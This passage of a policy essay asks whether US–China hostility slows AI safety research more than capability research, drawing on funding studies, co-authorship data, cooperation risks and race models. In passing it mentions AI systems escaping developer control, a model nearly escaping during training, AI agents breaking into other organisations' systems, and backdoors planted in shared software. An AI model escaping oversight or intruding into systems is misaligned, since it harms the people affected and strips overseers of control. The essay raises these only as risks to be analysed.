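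From 2019, the scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5 per cent less federal research money a year than the comparison group. Their funding from all sources fell by 10.8 per cent, though this estimate is less certain. By the end of 2021, 8 per cent of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5 per cent of the comparison group. Some of those who stopped may still be doing research at companies, which often publish little.

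Li and colleagues measured how much a scientist changed subject by comparing the journals cited in the scientist's new papers with those cited in earlier ones. Scientists with Chinese co-authors changed subject more after 2018. Among scientists who changed subject the most, the gap in federal funding between those with and without Chinese co-authors was no longer significant. However, scientists who changed subject also received fewer citations, and in the fields with the most departures, which included nanotechnology and electronics, they lost even more funding.

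The pandemic, rather than politics, may explain part of the loss, since it began a year after the China Initiative and may have disrupted joint work with China more than joint work with other countries. The funding result also concerns public money, which the companies that build frontier AI hardly depend on.

This study comes closest to AI, because departures were especially common in engineering and computing, and in mathematics and the physical sciences. Li and colleagues do not say how many of these scientists worked on AI or on its safety. The pattern could even favour safety research, because a computer scientist who leaves a sensitive topic such as chip design under political pressure might see research on making AI systems reliable as a safer alternative. But officials might regard all AI research as sensitive, and then safety researchers would have the same reasons to leave.

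### How much this could slow the frontier

These studies give some idea of whether broken ties could slow the leading AI developers more than rivalry otherwise speeds them up. In the earlier example, rivalry delayed the frontier on balance only if obstacles cut the leaders' pace by more than 12.5 per cent. Flynn and colleagues found a smaller fall in output than that, even among the researchers most affected. If half of a laboratory's researchers were ethnically Chinese and each produced 10 per cent less, the laboratory would lose 5 per cent of its output.

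The true figure for an AI company could be lower, because many of its staff have strong financial reasons to stay. It could be higher if the company can't recruit the people it wants or the government imposes wartime secrecy. A break as complete as the one in 1914 would be much more serious, although the one-third loss was in a field that had relied heavily on its enemies' research.

### Why a small field might lose more

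Broken ties do most harm where researchers depend on ideas from abroad and cannot replace them, as was true of American biochemists in 1914. AI safety fits this description better than capability research does, though this is an inference and not a finding of any of these studies. Safety is a much smaller field. If only three groups in the world work on a particular way of detecting deception in AI systems and one of them is in the rival country, cutting ties may leave the other two with only each other to learn from and to check their results. Dozens of companies work on making models more capable, and many pursue similar ideas. A developer with a large private budget can also hire people to rediscover a method that a foreign competitor has kept secret.

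A rough estimate of a field's loss is the product of three numbers: the share of its useful ideas that come from abroad, the share of those foreign ideas that hostility blocks, and the share of the blocked ideas that researchers cannot replace. The table uses invented figures. It assumes that capability research takes 30 per cent of its ideas from abroad, that hostility blocks half of the foreign ideas in both fields, and that safety researchers can replace only a fifth of what they lose.

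| Safety ideas from abroad | Blocked capability ideas that developers replace | Cut in safety progress (*b*) | Cut in capability progress (*a*) | Safety work done at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 80 per cent | 12 per cent | 3 per cent | 9 per cent less |
| 10 per cent | 80 per cent | 4 per cent | 3 per cent | 1 per cent less |
| 10 per cent | 50 per cent | 4 per cent | 7.5 per cent | 4 per cent more |

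In the first row, cutting ties hurts safety research much more than capability research because safety researchers can't make up the loss. The difference almost disappears if safety researchers take few ideas from the rival country. The last row shows that cutting ties can even leave more safety work done by the time the threshold is reached, if capability researchers depend more on foreign ideas and cannot easily replace them.

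We have good reason to take the last row seriously. American AI companies recruit from all over the world, including China, and learn from Chinese open-weight models. Money may also be a poorer substitute for ideas than it seems. In the First World War study, the most productive scientists lost five to 15 times as many papers as the less productive ones, although they had produced far more to begin with. If the best people gain most from new ideas, a company with many of them may lose a lot when those ideas stop arriving.

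Safety research also has some protection because much of it takes place inside the same wealthy companies, which can move staff to it, as Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026. Academic safety researchers who rely on public grants are more exposed, and so are small groups that need foreign colleagues to check their work. The effect could also differ between countries. If Chinese safety researchers use American work more than Americans use theirs, cutting ties would slow safety research mainly in China, while American companies would still determine how fast the most advanced AI develops. Joint papers on AI and AI safety are some indication of how closely the two countries work together, though researchers can also learn from people they have never written with.

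## Whether safety knowledge still passes between the United States and China

### Joint papers

American AI safety researchers write more papers with colleagues in China than with colleagues in any other foreign country. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) counts American safety papers by where their foreign co-authors work, and a paper with co-authors in several foreign countries counts once for each. China overtook Britain as the largest partner in 2017 and has stayed ahead, though the figures leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete.

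Americans working without foreign co-authors produce a large majority of AI safety research. American safety researchers therefore probably take only a small share of their ideas from China, while Chinese researchers may depend much more on American work.

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, studied AI research as a whole, using nearly two million papers from 1990 to 2021. Counting joint papers can mislead because large countries publish more papers. In 2021, for example, French researchers wrote 198 papers with Italians and only 52 with Tunisians, but the papers with France made up almost 15 per cent of Tunisia's international papers and 5 per cent of Italy's. The researchers therefore calculated how many papers two countries would write together if each kept the same number of joint papers and partner countries but found its partners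 at random. They did the same for citations.

The United States and China have written more joint papers and cited each other more since 2000, but both numbers have grown more slowly than the countries' research output would predict. China could still be the main partner of American safety researchers. Suppose Chinese researchers write 30 per cent of all AI papers outside the United States but appear on only 20 per cent of American papers with foreign co-authors, and no other country appears on more than 15 per cent. China would then be the largest partner, even though the two countries work together less than China's output would predict.

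The divergence began long before the recent hostility, so rivalry cannot be its only cause. The data also end before the American chip controls of 2022. Gallo and colleagues measure how unlikely the shortfall would be by chance, so their result is not an estimate of how much research the two countries have lost.

Researchers in France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel could pass safety results between the United States and China even if direct ties weaken further, because those six countries have moved closer to both. Britain and Germany have moved closer to the United States and away from China.

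### Why a rival might give safety knowledge away

Safety knowledge is partly a shared good. An AI system that escapes its developer's control, or helps someone make a dangerous virus, can do harm far from the country where it was built. A method that prevents such a disaster in China therefore also protects Americans, and the United States can still use the method after sharing it with China.

Suppose, as before, that two developers each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, for a combined risk of 19 per cent, and that a disaster would harm both countries. The American developer then finds a method that halves its own risk, which lowers the combined risk to 14.5 per cent. If it gives the method to the Chinese developer and the method works equally well there, the combined risk falls to just under 10 per cent. Sharing helps even if the Chinese developer becomes somewhat bolder as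 a result, as long as its risk stays below the original 10 per cent.

Other safety knowledge mainly benefits its owner. A method that makes a military drone more reliable is an advantage in war, and one that stops a chatbot from insulting customers helps the company selling the chatbot. Even when both countries face the same danger, each may be tempted to let the other pay for the research.

Rivals have cooperated on sensitive technologies before. Bucknall and colleagues mention that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The Open Skies Treaty let member countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, which reduced the risk that uncertainty would lead to war. Rivals have also jointly funded projects such as the ITER fusion reactor. A comparable step in AI might be to share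 a technique that reliably stops a system from copying and improving itself without human approval, if sharing it gave away no commercial or military secrets.

### What holds governments back

The main difficulty is that safety research can also make AI more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people prefer. This makes models both safer and more useful. A government that wants new capabilities for itself may not want to pay for research that advances them everywhere.

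Cooperation could also help the follower more than the leader. The leader has more to teach, and a follower that gains access to the leader's experts or computers for a safety project may learn things that help it catch up.

Bucknall and colleagues describe two further risks. Joint research can expose secrets about other technologies. For instance, to estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's networks, researchers need to know where those networks are weak. A hostile partner could also use the project to cause harm, perhaps by adding a backdoor, or secret way in, to software that both sides use.

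Existing rules for scientists only partly address these risks. They typically involve checking a foreign colleague's military links and consulting lists of sanctioned people and controlled goods. Most don't cover the details of particular technologies, so researchers can't use them to identify which safety topics would reveal something dangerous.

### Four kinds of safety research

Bucknall and colleagues judge how serious these risks are in four areas of safety research. The table gives an example of each area and one of its main risks.

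| Area | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A country shapes the standard to favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster for safety experiments | A partner tampers with it or uses it to build something dangerous |
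| Evaluation | Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack | The test reveals secrets or helps a rival improve its models |

They conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. Verification can be fairly safe because it tests a claim that one side has already made. For example, it can check a developer's claim that it trained a model on a particular dataset, rather than find out what data the developer used. Governments can also agree in advance on what inspectors may see, as the Open Skies Treaty did by limiting the resolution of aerial photographs. A country might still build a hidden flaw into the verification method so that it could fake compliance, but developing the method in public and rewarding people who find flaws would make this harder.

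Protocols, which are written procedures and standards, mostly record what all sides already know, so writing them together reveals little. Both countries can also build on existing documents, because several leading Chinese developers have signed voluntary safety commitments and many Western companies have published similar frameworks.

Infrastructure is riskier to share because it has many uses. A computing cluster that runs safety experiments, for example, can also train a dangerous model. Software for running tests is less sensitive, and one such program, Inspect, from the UK's AI Safety Institute, has already been used in an international testing exercise.

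The risk of sharing an evaluation depends on what it tests. Rivals can study whether models give false or biased answers without revealing much. Tests of dangerous abilities are more sensitive, partly because evaluators try to get the best performance they can out of a model, and their methods could help a rival improve its own. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their models. Someone who wants a dangerous capability can also use a test score as a target.

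These are judgements about risk, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to compare the benefits. The safest knowledge to share may also be the least useful. For example, a protocol that contains only what both countries already know adds little safety knowledge, though it may persuade careless developers to apply what others have learned.

Verification could be much more useful, mainly because it might help governments agree to slow down. Reliable checks would make cheating harder, and cheating was Amodei's worry about a broad agreement with Beijing. In the formula, the checks would help more by slowing capability progress than by speeding up safety research. But most current methods are far from providing such checks. Methods for checking computing hardware are at an early stage and would have to resist tampering, and mathematical proofs of how software behaves do not yet work for language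 models.

### Official contact since 2024

The two governments have talked about AI much less than their scientists have. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed it when they met in 2023, the first time American and Chinese presidents had done so. Officials held a meeting devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

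The current dialogue grew out of trade talks. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI during trade negotiations in New York, according to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to a regular dialogue and an incident channel. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round would be in November.

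China would prefer the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, but its foreign ministry said after the visit that it was also willing to keep talking to Washington (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)). Since Trump opposes global regulation, talks between the two governments may be the only format that both accept.

The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that officials were preparing to hold the November round on the 27th. It is unclear whether that meeting took place. If it did, the agenda may have included the exchange of testing practices Bessent had said he expected.

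Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent claimed there was an agreement on military decisions, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account was more general and mentioned preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the American side has not explained how much human involvement is enough. It could mean that a commander must approve every strike, or only the operation as a whole.

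Other disputes could disrupt the talks. They take place within the trade negotiations, so a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt them, and the present trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Washington also tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said that a technological lead was the best American defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A government with this view has good reason not to share its tests of models' hacking ability with China.

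The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1, whereas the United States and China have mostly stated common aims and promised to talk. This difference gives some idea of how much cooperation is lost to hostility, but it probably overstates the loss, because Britain is an unusually close ally and even a friendly China might not get the same access.

### Whether an incident channel would work

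The incident channel would carry information that governments can hardly get any other way. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche considered the possibility that AI agents could accidentally break into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, much as OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' websites. He wrote that it is unclear how one government would convince the other that the break-in was not a deliberate attack.

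A direct line would let the two governments talk quickly, but a government that had launched an attack could use it to claim the attack was an accident. A government reporting a real accident would need to provide evidence, such as records of what the AI agents did and what instructions they had. It might hesitate to share the most convincing records because they could reveal how capable the system was and how its developer lost control of it. The line would be more useful if the other government could check the records without seeing all of them.

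The two governments also have to decide when to use it. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a hack that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. A common definition of an incident is one of the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues suggest rivals could develop together, and developing it would not require either side to give up secrets.

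### What crosses the border without permission

Hostility will slow safety research more than capability research if capability knowledge leaks abroad anyway but safety knowledge spreads only when someone chooses to share it. It is largely true that capability knowledge leaks anyway, as the distillation of American models shows.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Kai-Fu Lee, the first head of Microsoft's research laboratory in China, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Knowledge also moved out of China when, in 2015, a team at the same laboratory introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI research worldwide.

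But safety knowledge can travel by some of the same routes. Anthropic published its experiments with automated safety researchers and its assessment of its own cybersecurity incidents, and Chinese developers can read both. It did not need to trust China to publish them, because it had other reasons to do so, such as its reputation with customers and regulators. A safety researcher who moves to a Chinese company can also bring knowledge of tests and past failures. The United States and China both contributed to an early edition of the *International AI Safety Report*.

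Chinese open-weight models also help safety researchers in other countries, who can look inside a model, retrain it and try to break its safeguards without asking the developer. If they publish what they find, the Chinese developer can learn from it too. Closed models such as Claude don't allow this kind of access. But even with open-weight models, outside researchers cannot see the developer's private tests or learn about failures it fixed before release.

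The claim is therefore too strong for published research, but it holds for information that developers keep to themselves. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, as Bucknall and colleagues note, so they miss accidents that never reach the press. A foreign competitor can collect a model's answers through customer accounts, but it can't use those accounts to find out whether the model nearly escaped during training. Designers of tests for dangerous abilities also often have good reason to keep the details private. Spies might steal this information, but they are probably more interested in methods that would make their own country's AI stronger.

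Commercial competition explains some of this secrecy, as it does for capability methods, and companies may also fear lawsuits or embarrassment. But friendly governments could require reports from their companies and share them with each other.

The amount of research at stake may be small. Suppose that a fifth of the useful safety ideas each country gets from the other arrive only if the sender is willing to share them, and that hostility blocks all of that fifth. American safety researchers would lose 2 per cent of their ideas if they get a tenth of them from China, and Chinese safety researchers would lose 10 per cent if they get half of theirs from the United States.

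Those percentages may understate the harm, because the missing information could be some of the most valuable. The developer at the frontier is usually the first to see a new kind of failure. If China is about seven months behind, a prompt warning from an American company would reach Chinese developers roughly seven months before they built a system with the same abilities. Without the warning, they might discover the problem only when their own system failed in the same way.

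## What race models and experiments say about safety effort

A warning about a dangerous failure helps only if the developer that receives it is willing to slow down and fix the problem. Competition may make developers less willing to do so. Researchers study this with *race models*, mathematical models of competitors who trade safety against speed.

In some race models, competitors choose how much to put into safety. In others, competitors can't change the pace of safety work, so *b*, the fraction by which rivalry slows safety progress, is zero by assumption. Models of the second kind can show whether competition brings dangerous AI sooner, but not whether it slows safety research.

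### Winning by taking fewer precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

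A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 after a disaster. If another team builds a safe AI, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, which is 0.8 for team A and 0.5 for team B, and their enmity is 1. If A chooses a safety level of 0.3, its score is 0.8 minus 0.3, or 0.5. B can match that only by dropping all precautions, which gains it nothing because an AI built without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. A therefore wins, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If A chose a higher safety level, B could win while still taking some precautions, and would try to.

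With an enmity of 0.5, A can still win with a safety level of 0.6. Its score is then 0.2, so B would have to cut its own safety below 0.3 to win. B's expected payoff would be just under 0.3 if it won that way and 0.3 if it lost (0.6 × 0.5), so it has no reason to undercut A. The chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

When capabilities are public, the stronger team's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The argument for slowing a rival depends on the leader spending its lead on safety, which it does in this model. But measures that lengthen the lead can reduce safety if they also increase enmity. If they raise the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

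### Knowing a rival's strength

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't even know that. The table is based on their formulas with *μ* = 1, where dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible capability advantage.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
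|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 per cent | 56 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 2 | 1 | 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60 per cent | 72 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 5 | 1 | 80 per cent | 83 per cent | 83 per cent |

More enmity and more teams raise the risk in every column. The risk is also higher when teams know something about capabilities than when they know nothing. Teams that know they are close in capability keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other, until little is left. Teams that know only their own capability take large risks when they are weak.

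Extra teams can lower the risk instead of raising it if capability matters much more than skimping on safety. With *μ* = 5, an enmity of 0.5 and teams that know only their own capability, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found that revealing capabilities lets competitors relax if they are far apart but makes them compete harder if they are close. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues likewise show that revealing capabilities is safer when one side has a large lead. Two teams with an enmity of 1 that don't know the gap between them face a 50 per cent risk of disaster. Learning that the gap is 0.6 lowers the risk to 40 per cent, whereas learning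 that it is 0.1 raises the risk to 90 per cent.

Teams in this model choose their level of safety, so it can show how competition reduces precautions. But they choose only once and learn nothing by waiting. The model therefore helps answer whether a leader would use its lead for safety, but it can't show whether safety research slows by a larger fraction than capability research.

### Racing ahead of safety research

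*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds time to the race. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, the highest capability that is safe given existing research and institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. If the more capable firm passes this threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall as its rival's grows.

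The result depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur once firms have passed the safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with pacing, in which firms that are level advance only as fast as safety does. They look for stable behaviour, where neither firm gains by changing its plan while the other keeps to its own. The table uses the profit figures from their numerical examples, and its unit of time is how long a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability.

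| Stable behaviour | Hazard if *g* is 0.5 | Hazard if *g* is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 |
| Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Pacing | Above 1 | Above 0.2 |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth the firms get when both race instead of both pacing. If the hazard is below that, even cooperating firms would prefer to race. The upper limit is the growth a leader loses by slowing down while its rival keeps racing, which is larger because the follower catches up. If the hazard is above that, a leader does better by slowing down even if its rival won't.

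Between the limits, both firms do better under pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. An agreement, or even just a shared expectation of restraint, would make the most difference in this situation.

Safety work advances at a fixed rate in this model, but racing leaves less of it done by the time firms reach any given level of capability. If *g* is 0.5, racing leaves half as much done as pacing does.

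The model also suggests that hostility can both slow safety research directly and, as a result, give firms a reason to race. Suppose that the hazard is a constant 0.3 and that hostility slows safety research from 0.9 to 0.5, for example by cutting ties between researchers. Pacing is stable at the faster rate, but only racing is stable at the slower one, because firms would have to give up more growth while waiting for safety. Pacing can also fail if safety starts too far behind, since a leader may then prefer the risk to a long wait.

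### When firms stop and whether others notice

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new models private for a while. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds, so a longer delay makes cheating more attractive. At intermediate hazards, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. At lower hazards they can't sustain it however short the delay, and at higher hazards they can however long it is. With *g* at 0.5 and a constant hazard, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Outside evaluators who report on internal models could shorten the delay.

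This is compatible with the finding that knowledge of rivals increases danger, because the two models concern different kinds of knowledge. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single choice, while the firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* watch what their rivals do and can respond. A developer may take more risk if it knows a rival is close, but less if it knows the rival has kept its promise to slow down. Governments that want to control the pace of AI development therefore need evidence of what developers are doing more than they need rankings of their models.

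The model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) does not include safety research. Two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The hazard grows or stays the same as the technology advances, and it disappears once both firms have stopped. Each firm weighs this hazard against the percentage by which further development would raise its profits.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, competition pushes the technology only a limited distance further. Suppose, for example, that the hazard starts at zero and rises by 1 percentage point a year, while another year of development initially raises profits by 10 per cent. A monopolist whose gain shrinks by 1 percentage point a year stops after five years. If the gain shrinks by only two-thirds of a point a year for a firm whose competitor keeps level, the competing firms stop after five to six years.

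Slow detection can remove that limit. If a firm learns too late that its rival has stopped, racing until there is a disaster can become stable. Distrust can have the same effect, because a firm has no reason to stop first if it thinks its rival never will. But faster detection doesn't always help. With moderate trust, it can lead each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and an early stop becomes possible again only when detection is fast enough.

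These results explain why developers that want to stop might keep going, but the model leaves out safety research. It assumes that time spent at one level of technology never makes the next level safer, so it can't show whether a delay is useful.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm chooses how to divide limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. This model is the most relevant one here because competition in it can change the rates of capability and safety progress at once.

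Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. AGI then tends to arrive earlier and is more dangerous when it does. Even a small shift can matter. If an industry divides its resources equally between capability and safety, and competition then moves a tenth of the total from safety to capability, capability gets 60 per cent and safety 40. Assuming that progress is proportional to resources, capability advances 20 per cent faster and safety 20 per cent slower. Because capability also reaches the threshold sooner, a third less safety work gets done before then.

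The model also has a critical market size. Below it, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI. Above it, they expect AGI to leave them worse off but race anyway, because they would rather reach it themselves than let another firm do so. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI more dangerous on arrival if the market is on one side of the critical size and less dangerous if it is on the other. Cutting resources, as chip controls do, therefore delays AGI in this model but does not necessarily make it safer. However, chip controls restrict only some competitors, while the model changes resources for all of them.

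### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure what makes AI companies race. In its model, each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capability research. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, and the rest serves customers. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company could win a commercial prize, and its odds are better if it reaches the end of this period early, but a catastrophe caused by any company would destroy the gains of all of them.

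Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. He calculates that under a common rule that maximised their joint expected gains, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 per cent. Safety knowledge accumulates at the same constant pace in both cases, so the companies would know almost four times as much about safety at the end of the longer period.

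Gan splits the pressure to race into three parts by asking how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a company would accept the delay. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards.

| Source of pressure | Required cut in hazard, percentage points per month |
|---|---|
| Preferring profits sooner | 0.25 |
| Ignoring the danger to the other companies | 0.5 |
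| Better odds of winning the prize | 7.5 |
| Total for a racing company | About 8.3 |

Companies bound by the common rule would accept the delay for a cut of only 0.25 points, because they would weigh the danger to everyone and no company could improve its odds by hurrying.

The prize accounts for most of the pressure in this calculation, but its share of the extra risk depends on the order in which the calculation removes the causes. Removing the prize's reward for speed before changing anything else closes 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If companies already count the full danger that their own research creates, removing the reward closes a further 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two figures is 65 per cent. It falls to 44 per cent in a version where the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent instead of 75.

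These numbers are illustrative, not measured. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose that share. The large role of the prize follows partly from that assumption. If the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes the companies choose that share.

Gan also models a rule that makes companies do more safety research. Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 per cent speeds up safety learning by about 62 per cent. The companies respond to the lower danger by racing harder, which offsets part of the benefit, and they finish in about 15.8 months instead of 18. They still finish with about 42 per cent more safety knowledge, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be about 4 per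 cent. According to Gan, the White House accord of September 2026 has the same weakness as the research rule, because it calls for audits but sets no limit on speed.

A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would. When one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its two competitors cut capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring.

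Adding companies makes each of them race harder. Two companies would take almost 28 months and four would take less than 15. Gan leaves out foreign competitors, so the pressure he describes would exist even if the United States and China were friendly. International rivalry could add to that pressure by keeping some developers outside any common rule.

In Gan's model, as in Bostrom's model of when to launch AGI, a delay is useless if companies learn nothing about safety during it. In that case, slowing down only prolongs exposure to dangerous systems.

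### An AI race in the laboratory

Models assume that competitors calculate their best choice, whereas experiments show what people actually do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the decisions of 338 people recruited online. Each participant played a company in a two-player race and chose between "safe" and "unsafe" development in every round. A safe choice moved the player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff.

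The race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The risk of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the participant's group.

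Even at the highest risk level, players had a strong incentive to make an unsafe choice once. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 90 per cent, two players who always chose safely would earn 59 points each. A player who made one unsafe choice against an opponent who always chose safely would win outright with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and could expect about 99 points.

Participants chose the unsafe option often:

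| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 97 | 64 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 105 | 56 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 136 | 56 per cent |

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would act more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60. They found no difference. They also predicted that people's general willingness to take risks would be related to how often they chose the unsafe option, and found no clear link. They added the 10 per cent group later, and its participants made more unsafe choices than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation.

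The findings about competition come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after these predictions failed. The strongest finding is that people tended to match their opponents. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Part of this link may reflect lasting differences between pairs. The link was much weaker, and just short of statistical significance, in the analysis planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being riskier throughout.

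The evidence that falling behind leads people to make unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing unsafely by about a quarter in one analysis (*p* = 0.048). The estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant without adjusting for each player's first choice (*p* = 0.113). In a simpler analysis that averages over what both players had just done, people who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose the unsafe option. The experiment gives only limited support to the worry that slowing a follower makes it more reckless.

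### What a laboratory game can show about states

Under the game's particular incentives, participants took many risks and tended to respond to unsafe choices by making unsafe choices themselves, even though they had no history of hostility and no voters or military to please. This makes it more plausible that the structure of a race is enough by itself to reduce caution.

The experiment can't show how much competition reduces caution, because every participant had a competitor. Measuring that would require a comparison group that developed the technology alone. The risks also fell only on the winner, whereas a serious AI disaster could harm both countries. People might be more careful if their choices could ruin everyone, or less careful because others would bear part of the harm.

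States also decide differently from individuals playing for a few pounds. Officials consult experts and allies, negotiate with the other side, and have months or years to think. They may face pressures the game leaves out, such as fear of attack. The game also made unsafe choices faster by design and included no safety research that could build up over time. The results can therefore support an explanation of why rivals copy each other's risks, but they can't provide values for *a* and *b*.

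### Where the models agree

| Model | What competitors choose | Safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Level of precautions | Competitors choose it once, and no time passes |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Speed of capability work | Advances at a constant rate |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | When to stop | None |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to divide resources between speed and safety | Competitors choose it |
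| Gan | Share of computing power for capability research | Always gets the same share |

In all these models, competitors can take more risk than they would if they decided together, because each gains from being ahead but bears only part of the harm it might cause. A larger reward for winning makes this problem worse, and more competitors usually do too.

The models agree much less about safety research. Only the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues lets competition change the speed of both kinds of work, and it finds that competition speeds up capability and slows safety. The others support the narrower claim that competitors take fewer precautions or leave less time for research. None includes secrecy about safety findings or broken ties between scientists, which could slow safety research even if every developer wanted more of it.

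All of them also compare competition with coordination or with fewer competitors, so we can learn little from them about the baseline in which firms compete but their governments are friendly.

### When competition does not reduce safety

A large lead can remove the pressure to skimp on safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team whose lead is at least as large as its enmity takes every precaution, because a follower would have to give up too much safety to catch up. Teams that know nothing about their capabilities also take every precaution if the benefit of skimping is small enough.

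Competitors may also restrain themselves if they face a serious shared danger. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader may slow down when the hazard is high, even though its rival keeps racing. The leader only has to believe that going faster would probably destroy its own profits, so this requires no goodwill or international agreement.

Complete openness about capabilities has a similar effect in Gan's model. If every company publishes its findings immediately, no company can get ahead by doing more research, and its research makes the frontier they all share more dangerous. Each company then prefers the pace that a common rule would set. Real open-weight releases fall far short of this, because developers publish late and keep some methods private. Sharing everything with a foreign rival would also require a government to give up its lead, which rivalry makes it unwilling to do.

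Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a competitor can sometimes help if it is a cautious public project, so the effect of another competitor depends partly on its goals.

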